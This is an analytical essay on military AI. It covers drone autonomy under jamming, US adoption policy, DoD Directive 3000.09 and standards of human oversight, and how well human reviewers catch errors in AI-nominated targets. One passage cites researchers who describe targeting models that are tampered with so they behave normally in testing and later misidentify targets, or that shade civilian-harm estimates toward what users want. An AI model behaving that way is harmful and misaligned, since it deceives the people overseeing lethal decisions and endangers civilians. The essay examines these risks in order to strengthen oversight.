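Jamming has given Ukraine a direct reason to put AI in its drones. Ukraine and Russia each build millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, and Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. Most still depend on a human pilot, and jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone. Ukrainian companies have therefore added AI that lets a drone continue towards a target its pilot has already chosen. One of them, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. A March 2025 CSIS report, cited by Steckler, found that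 AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remained imprecise.

Drones that rely on onboard AI after losing their link are probably the best evidence that military AI can make a practical difference at low cost. They are weaker evidence for integration, because the onboard AI is useful when the network has failed and the drone can't update the shared map or receive a new order. Jamming may push armies towards weapons that are more autonomous and less connected.

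Many Ukrainian units now avoid jamming without using AI, by steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Swarms of drones that coordinate with one another remain immature, and in January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of the technology "overstated".

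### Better models, slow networks

General-purpose models have made military AI easier to obtain. Mishra and colleagues point out that a small state that could never afford to train a model can license one, now that several leading companies have dropped their bans on military use. The Pentagon is much richer but depends on the same companies. Hegseth wants the military to have their newest models within 30 days of public release, and has made this a main criterion for future purchases. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

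President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adopting AI faster, adapting commercial and open-source systems, ensuring that the systems are reliable and controllable, and keeping commanders and agency heads accountable. Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. He also ordered them to start sharing data and models for missions they have in common.

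Analysts disagree about what kind of policy this is. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees Trump's June directives as a more cautious turn after a period of leaving AI companies fairly free. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than change.

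The disagreement is mostly about the safeguards. The order requires testing and control, but Kane and Chaudhry object that it neither assigns the work to an office nor funds it. There is little dispute about adoption, since Trump tells agencies to use more AI and to get it sooner. The order is therefore good evidence of the direction of policy under any of these readings.

After a model is delivered, officials must still certify that the software is secure before it can run on a government network, and a single authorisation can take twelve to eighteen months. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers that Kane and Chaudhry cite, no one reported getting one in under six months. At that rate, a model would be out of date by the time it could be used, despite the 30-day rule. Engineers can also wait most of a year for a security clearance.

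Adoption figures can hide how little AI has been integrated. The advocacy group ARI reports that the Pentagon created more than 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of 2026, but that count does not show how many people use the agents or for what. In an undated survey from the trade publication MeriTalk, 97 per cent of respondents credited generative AI with measurable productivity gains, yet fewer than a quarter said they were scaling AI across their workflows. Some 88 per cent said their organisation was more likely to start a new pilot than to expand an existing one, a pattern that can leave an organisation with plenty of AI but little integration for years.

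### Budgets, commands and careers

Hegseth's strategy gives officers personal reasons to use AI. He told every service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI integration lead within 30 days. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy now face a budget review. Whether an AI project keeps its funding will depend largely on how much it is used and how it affects the mission. Usage is much easier to measure than effect, so there is an obvious risk that units will use AI to raise their usage figures even when it doesn't help the mission.

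The largest organisational change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead the command, which will have some of the powers of a separate armed service and is supposed to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that a military needs a system built to adapt. The command will therefore both buy and use equipment, so that operators and engineers can revise drones together. Hegseth also announced new job categories that would let specialists in autonomy build a whole career in the field.

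Other institutions are moving in the same direction. The Army has created its own autonomy command (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). Myers and Tucker (2026) report that each service will set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). In Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a four-star command for robotic warfare in its version of the annual defence bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

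The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet secure. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Funding is a harder problem. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds were to come from a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October.

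Annual venture capital investment in defence technology rose from $7 billion a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as AI. Even the 2028 forecast is less than 4 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States alone appropriated for defence in 2026.

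Careers and budgets can keep a project going whether or not it works. Steckler served in a squadron that paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, an arrangement the Army began testing in 2014. Crews found the drones increasingly obsolete, and some units left them behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. Institutional commitment is therefore a good reason to expect more military AI, but it is weak evidence that the AI helps.

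### Earlier revolutions and missed targets

American strategists made similar forecasts in the 1990s, when many predicted a "revolution in military affairs" in which networked sensors and precision weapons would remove most of the uncertainty from war. US forces adopted those technologies and took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, but then spent years fighting insurgents who hid among civilians and were hard for sensors to detect. The forecasters were right about what the military would buy and how quickly it could defeat a conventional army, but they badly overestimated how much such a victory would do to end a war.

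Connecting the services has also taken longer than planned. Since about 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to link sensors and weapons across the whole military, an effort now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). Hegseth's strategy shows that some of the remaining work is basic. He ordered all parts of the department to hand over catalogues of their data within 30 days, which a May 2021 memo had already required them to create. He also gave anyone who refuses a data request seven days to justify the refusal, which suggests that data is still not being shared freely.

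The Biden administration launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years, but by August 2025 the initiative had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Steckler blames slow purchasing, divided responsibilities and a weak industrial base. He also describes the LUCAS attack drone as a success. American engineers copied it from an Iranian design, and it was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract.

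Replicator gives more reason to doubt forecasts about hardware than forecasts about software. Palantir can give another thousand officers access to Maven without building a factory, but drones need motors and batteries, and many of those come from China. Drones also have little room for computing, and the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. The forecast is therefore much more likely to hold for software that helps staff find and choose targets than for large fleets of autonomous drones.

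### Wide adoption and winning wars

The US strikes on Iran are the obvious test of whether integrated AI decides wars, and so far they don't show that it does. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without producing strategic success or changing how America fights. He compares the count of targets to the counts of sorties and bombs in the Vietnam War, which were also impressive but a poor measure of progress. AI may still have made a difference, since nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without it. But destroying targets faster helps only if destroying them brings the enemy closer to giving in. Any advantage may also shrink as the other side adopts similar tools or learns to deceive the ones used against it.

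Steckler expects that a total war with a country like China would remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers to integrating AI, though not the technical and industrial ones. But he fears that by then it might be too late to redesign training, supply and doctrine around the new systems. Governments that share this fear have a reason to integrate AI in peacetime, before they know whether doing so works.

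AI integration matters for human oversight even if AI never determines the outcome of a war. A system can still put the wrong truck on a target list, and it can repeat that error thousands of times if enough units use it.

It would count against the forecast of wide adoption if Congress left the Autonomous Warfare Command without funding or legal authority past October 2027, if the seven projects kept missing their demonstrations, if surveys kept finding many pilot projects but few connected workflows, or if commanders who have used Maven in combat chose to switch parts of it off. One missed deadline would be weak evidence, because the Pentagon misses deadlines for things it eventually adopts. Several of these developments together, over two or three years, would suggest that integration is fashionable among leaders but that working units are quietly declining it.

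The claim that integration will decide wars is harder to test, because the side with better AI usually also has more aircraft and more money. The Pentagon could get some evidence from exercises by running the same units through the same scenario with and without the connected system, against an opponent free to jam and deceive them, and measuring both their speed and how often they choose wrong targets. If the units did no better with the system, or lost their advantage as soon as the jamming began, the case for integration would be much weaker.

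## What counts as human oversight of an integrated system

Governments, campaigners and philosophers use four main standards for how much control people should keep over military force: a human in the loop, a human on the loop, "appropriate levels of human judgment" and meaningful human control. Even officials mix them up. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive never uses that phrase, and one of its main purposes is to set out how the military can get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets without further action by an operator.

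### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person intervenes. In practice, the two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer is too busy or unsure to respond to a proposed missile strike on a truck, the strike doesn't happen with a human in the loop, but it goes ahead with a human on the loop.

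Just Security matches these terms to the directive's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a human is in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets but lets an operator stop it, so a human is on the loop. Some weapons, like the Patriot, change category with their operating mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which stops incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

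Both terms describe a person's place in a process, but they don't make clear which process or what the person knows. In an integrated system, the officer who approves the strike is in the loop at the end but may have had no part in the software's earlier choices.

### What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 original. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to "allow" the people who command and operate them to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when applying force.

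More specific requirements support this rule. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources. Lawyers must review the weapon, and the armed services must certify that its operators are properly trained.

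Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, environment or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the basic rule on human judgement.

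| Treatment under the directive | Systems |
|---|---|
| Not covered | Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, and anything that is not a weapon system |
| Covered, but exempt from senior review | Semi-autonomous weapons; operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles; non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against objects |
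| Covered, with senior review | All other autonomous weapons |

The directive sets out which weapons need extra scrutiny but bans none outright. Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it prohibits certain kinds of weapon. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many colleagues believed autonomous weapons were forbidden. This belief may help explain why, according to Breaking Defense, no weapon had needed the senior review as of 2019. Developers may have avoided proposing such weapons, designed them to fit the exemptions, or lacked the technology.

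In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to US policy.

### Why "appropriate" has no precise test

The directive's glossary has 17 entries but none for "appropriate", and the omission is deliberate. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates, its function, the time available and the ways it might fail. There is a good case for this flexibility, because a minute may be plenty for deciding whether to fire on a missile coming in over open sea but far too little for a truck near a village.

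Nobody outside the review can tell whether a weapon has met the standard. Two sets of officials could look at the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the text. The word "allow" adds to the uncertainty, because a design can allow an operator to use judgement in an attack without ensuring that anybody does. Human Rights Watch (2023), which favours a treaty, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. A Senate defence bill borrows the directive's phrase but doesn't define it either.

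### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 helped bring the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons from about 2013. The phrase became popular before anybody had worked out what "meaningful" required. The most influential attempt to work this out is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), which starts from the question of when people are responsible for their own actions.

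Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their account of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that account, people have the control over an action that responsibility requires if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while somebody outside needs help fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to act but can't act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, software and weapon as a single decision process and apply both conditions to it.

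Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They explain it through hypothetical changes to the facts. For example, the system would have to register whether children were at the target and, in either case, change its behaviour as the responsible people's reasons required.

A high accuracy score is not enough to pass this test. The two philosophers describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A model that recognises army trucks by the desert around them could do well in testing and fail in the same way. They also describe a case in which a British Goalkeeper gun in the Falklands war mistook an Argentine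 Exocet missile for a friendly one. The historical details are probably wrong, since the Royal Navy seems to have fitted Goalkeeper only after that war, but the example illustrates how a system could identify a missile's make when the captain cares about who fired it.

The second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions must trace back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

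Meaningful human control requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know that a truck-recognition model fails in rain but assume that checking is the officer's job. The officer accepts responsibility for the strike but believes the model works in any weather. No one has both the knowledge and the responsibility, so the strike is outside meaningful human control. An integrated system makes this more likely because it combines parts from several companies, whose engineers may never meet the people who approve strikes.

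In other ways the account is permissive, since the person with the right understanding doesn't have to be the operator or act near the time of the attack. This puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between two earlier positions. Peter Asaro and others held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control over an autonomous weapon if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they send it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a decision just before each attack, but doubt that following procedures guarantees that a commander understands the weapon.

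Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and is then clearly to blame.

Just Security considers "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous as "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is partly fair, since the philosophers' account of meaningful human control leaves open which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. But testers can still use the account. They can load the truck with bottled water, leave everything else the same, and see whether the strike still goes ahead. They can also check whether there is someone who understands the system and expects to answer for it.

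### The gap for decision-support systems

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out decision-support systems, even those that recommend targets. In the water-truck case, the software mislabels the truck, the officer selects it as a target, and the missile hits it. The missile could have passed every test in the directive without anyone having to test the software that caused the mistake.

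Whether the directive covers a function can depend on whether the military builds it into a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising the ones they select. The rules on testing, clear controls and auditable data apply to software that does this on board a drone, but probably not to the same software on a separate platform such as Maven. A tightly connected network could arguably count as one weapon system, but the directive does not settle this.

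Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures that an approving officer might never notice. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in testing but later misidentifies targets. A model could learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over ones that matter more. It could also give low estimates of civilian harm because its users want to see them. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, which makes them plausible in military use but doesn't show that they have affected a strike.

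Defenders of current policy reply that ordinary targeting rules already govern these tools. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Hegseth similarly told senators, according to CNN, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, whatever software they use. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for AI in general, under which staff should be able to understand AI systems and switch them off.

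The reply is right that existing law applies. An officer who strikes a truck without making feasible checks breaks the same rules whether the tip came from a scout or an AI model. It would also make little sense for three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to review every mapping and translation tool.

Targeting rules do little to ensure that the officer can actually carry out the checks. They require the officer to verify the target, but they don't require the supplier to display the evidence that the software discarded, or the armed services to test the software with a tired officer using it. CNN notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI can be used in the kill chain.

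The law also assumes a decision-maker whose judgement the software has not already influenced. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that identifies threats by how people walk. It might flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data, and an officer who shares the software's assumptions would not notice the mistake. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) fears that AI will reduce the judgement about civilian harm to arithmetic. Some militaries already use a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. A strike below the cutoff can look acceptable, although the legal test is whether the expected harm is excessive relative to the particular military advantage expected.

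According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Australian commanders must answer for AI-derived target recommendations that they did not produce and cannot fully audit, and they have ninety seconds to decide. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard.

Ordinary targeting rules can also change without public notice. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it. The doctrine reportedly foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. This is a second-hand account of an unpublished text whose exact wording could matter a great deal. If the account is accurate, the rules that are supposed to fill the gap are moving from humans in the loop to humans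 on the loop.

A reasonable remedy would be to apply the directive's requirements on testing, displays and training to any software that nominates targets, and keep the senior review for weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose something similar, with a named person accountable for each engagement, mandatory legal review, and a readable record of how the model reached its recommendation. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. That would probably catch more errors, but militaries would lose much of the time they bought the software to save.

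### The standards applied to three cases

In the first case, an officer approves trucks that a machine has nominated as targets, one by one, with two minutes for each. In the second, a ship's guns fire at incoming missiles unless the crew stops them. In the third, a commander approves attacks on "any army truck on this road between midnight and four", and the system finds and strikes the trucks without showing them to anyone.

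| Standard | Officer with two minutes | Ship's defences | Commander who approves criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Human on the loop | Met, since nothing happens without approval | Met if the crew can stop the guns in time | Met only if somebody watches and can intervene |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Unclear; the nominating software is probably not covered | Probably met; exempt from senior review | Possible, after senior review |
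| Meaningful human control | Doubtful | Likely in open sea | Depends on the criteria and the place |

The standards differ most on the first two cases. Under the in-the-loop standard, the officer's approvals are the best form of control and the ship's guns fall short. The standard of meaningful human control may well reverse that ranking. The officer would have approved the truck as a target whether it carried ammunition or water, so the approval did not depend on the fact that mattered. The ship's captain never approves individual shots, but may know exactly what the guns will do and switch them on only where nothing but a missile is likely to approach that fast. Using the same guns in a busy strait near an airport would be much harder to justify.

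Supervising the guns can also give the crew less control than it seems to. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second, the ship detects it at 20 kilometres, and the guns open fire at 2 kilometres, the crew has about 60 seconds to identify the missile and hold fire. Once the guns start, less than seven seconds remain before impact. If ten missiles arrive together, nobody can consider each one, so in practice the crew decides only whether to leave the system on.

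The commander's case exposes a problem in the directive's definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" chosen by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks, but under the directive a general class of targets doesn't count. A drone that searches for any army truck is therefore autonomous and needs senior review. If separate targeting software instead picks each truck and sends its coordinates to an ordinary missile, the missile is not being used as a semi-autonomous weapon, because no operator selected the truck, but it is also hard to call it autonomous, because it didn't select the truck itself.

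Even when a human approves an attack on a specific group of targets, the group may scatter before the attack begins. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers searching for the individual tanks.

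Supporters of meaningful human control would disagree about the commander. Asaro would reject the arrangement because nobody decides on each attack. Roorda could accept it if the commander had planned it properly. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the answer depends on whether the criteria pick out what the commander actually cares about. The criterion "army truck" almost certainly doesn't when villagers also use the road and the model can't detect who is driving.

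### What oversight needs in practice

Under any of these standards, the people responsible need information, time, competence, the authority to refuse, and a working way to stop the system. A serious lack of any one of these can make the others useless.

The officer needs information that could change the decision. A confidence score of 92 per cent is little help without the video, the alternative translation of the driver's message and some sign that three apparently separate pieces of evidence all depend on one phone. But everything added to the screen takes time to read. If replaying the video and checking the phone take six minutes, an officer with two minutes can't do both, however good the display is. A military could work out how long a proper check takes and set the number of targets accordingly, instead of setting the number first and dividing the available time among them.

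Competence requires knowing when a system is suitable to use, as well as how to operate it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how easily an enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. A standard eight-hour course for Maven operators is unlikely to cover all that. Skills can also fade, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to assess a target without it. Experiments on automation bias test how often reviewers miss a machine's mistakes.

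Directive 3000.09 requires clear controls but does not protect an officer who repeatedly refuses to approve targets. Formal authority to refuse means little if a unit's leaders want 1,000 decisions an hour and the officer has spent ten minutes on one truck. Refusal has to be a normal outcome that needs no more paperwork than approval. If time runs out before the officer decides, the target should drop off the list, unless the system is defending people from an immediate attack.

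A connected system is harder to stop than a gun. Suppose an analyst discovers at noon that the recognition model has been labelling water trucks as army trucks since dawn, and switches it off. This prevents new mistakes, but the old labels are still on the shared map, in the ranked list and perhaps in orders already on their way to pilots. Stopping the system properly also means finding and withdrawing everything that came from the faulty labels, which is possible only if the system recorded where each label went. Weapons that lose contact need a different solution. The directive lets a weapon that can't finish its attack as intended either break off or request more input from the operator. A jammed drone can't contact its operator, so its designers have to make it break off automatically.

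## Whether human review catches machine errors

A reviewer can stop a bad strike only if they notice something is wrong with it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI can reduce work that took hours or even days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with his statement. Even if both claims are true, a human's final decision is a weak safeguard when the person making it has little time or trusts the machine too much.

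### How much time each target gets

The average time for a review is easy to work out:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each on 1,000 targets would have 14.4 minutes per target. The 1,000 targets match the first day of the US campaign in Iran, and 20 is the size of the Maven team in Probasco's comparison. The 12 hours are a generous assumption because they leave no time for meals, meetings or shift handovers. If two people check every target, each has 7.2 minutes per target. Reviewers also have to read the nominations they reject, so if 1,000 strikes require 1,500 nominations, they would have 9.6 minutes for each nomination, even with only one person checking it.

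One objection is that planners had prepared many of the first day's targets long before. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 were old and needed only a three-minute check that nothing had changed. Those checks would take 2,400 minutes and leave an hour for each of the 200 new targets. But three minutes may be too little to find out that a barracks has become a clinic. If each check took 12 minutes, reviewers would have only 24 minutes for each new target. The pace also fell after the first day. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers would have about 42 minutes for each target.

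A large military could find enough people to check 1,000 targets a day properly. If each check takes two hours, the work takes 2,000 hours, which 167 reviewers could do in 12-hour shifts. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, therefore overstates the problem when it argues that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. A military may not want to assign that many reviewers, because saving staff is one of the main reasons to buy the software, but short reviews would then result from its staffing decision.

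The number of nominations could grow much further. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, imagines human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. This worries him even if every target is correct. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not attack everything. His argument is theoretical, but it raises the question of whether a lawful target is worth destroying, which a hurried reviewer may skip. An officer with 14 minutes will probably spend all of them checking whether the truck is military.

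### From machine errors to wrongful strikes

If a military strikes every target its reviewers approve, the number of wrongful strikes depends on three quantities:

wrongful strikes = nominations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

If a system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, the result is 20 wrongful strikes.

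A more accurate process can still make more mistakes if it leads to more strikes. Suppose that a slow, mostly human process leads to 100 strikes, 5 per cent of them wrong, and a faster process that uses AI software leads to 1,000 strikes, 2 per cent of them wrong. The slow process makes 5 mistakes and the fast one makes 20. Whether the software prevented or added mistakes depends on how many strikes the military would have carried out without it. If the military would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, the slow process would have made 50 mistakes, so the software prevented 30. If the extra 900 strikes happened only because of the software, it added 15 mistakes.

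The three quantities also affect each other. More nominations leave less time to review each one, which probably raises the share of errors that reviewers miss. A more accurate model can also raise that share. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 300 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The numbers below are assumptions that show how much this could matter.

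| Situation | Nominations | Share wrong | Share of errors missed | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre model, careful reviewers | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Better model, equally careful reviewers | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| Better model, complacent reviewers | 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 12 |
| Better model, complacent reviewers, more targets | 5,000 | 2% | 60% | 60 |

The better model is an improvement even when it makes reviewers complacent, but a much smaller one than its accuracy suggests. That improvement disappears if the military uses the added speed to strike five times as many targets.

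How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 30 per cent of wrong targets. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 70 per cent of what the first let through, and together they miss only 9 per cent. If they both rely on the same screen and therefore miss the same targets, together they still miss 30 per cent, and the second review only delays the decision.

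In practice the result will usually lie in between. Suppose 100 targets are wrong, and 20 of them look right on the screen because the software has discarded the evidence against them. Each reviewer misses those 20, and also misses 10 of the other 80 through inattention. If their lapses of attention are unrelated, two reviewers together miss about 21. A third would catch roughly one more, but adding more reviewers could not bring the number missed below 20. To catch those 20, someone has to look at different evidence, such as the raw video, or ask an analyst who hasn't seen the software's label.

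### Too much trust and too little

The share of errors that reviewers miss is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. Experiments can help, although they measure how people treat a machine's advice under artificial conditions. Besides automation bias, researchers look for its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

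*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

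People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to a beginner's mistake, in which people know enough about AI to trust it but too little to know its limits.

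However, the advice was right half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 aircraft right in five practice rounds, and guessing would have got them 2.5. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst. They listened more to the AI only when the adviser was described as still in training.

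In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

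The cadets' result is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The estimates adjust for this, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common.

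The same paper reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in 44 to 45 per cent of the easy AI rounds, but the number of rounds suggests that this figure includes cadets who did not reject the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper analyses 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with correct advice and stayed the same.

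*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides stronger evidence of too little trust in AI. For the study, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

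This is probably the most relevant experiment so far, because it used military personnel and a realistic interface. But it mainly measured whether people approved strikes, and a reviewer can approve fewer strikes without being better at identifying the wrong ones. For example, someone who rejects a fifth of the machine's nominations at random will, on average, reject a fifth of its errors and a fifth of its correct targets.

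In an Australian experiment, neither correct nor incorrect advice from simulated AI significantly changed how often trainee officers made the right choice about whether to shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 short films each, as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In some films a stranger approached with a rifle, and in others with a camera or a phone. The advice appeared in some of the films as labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

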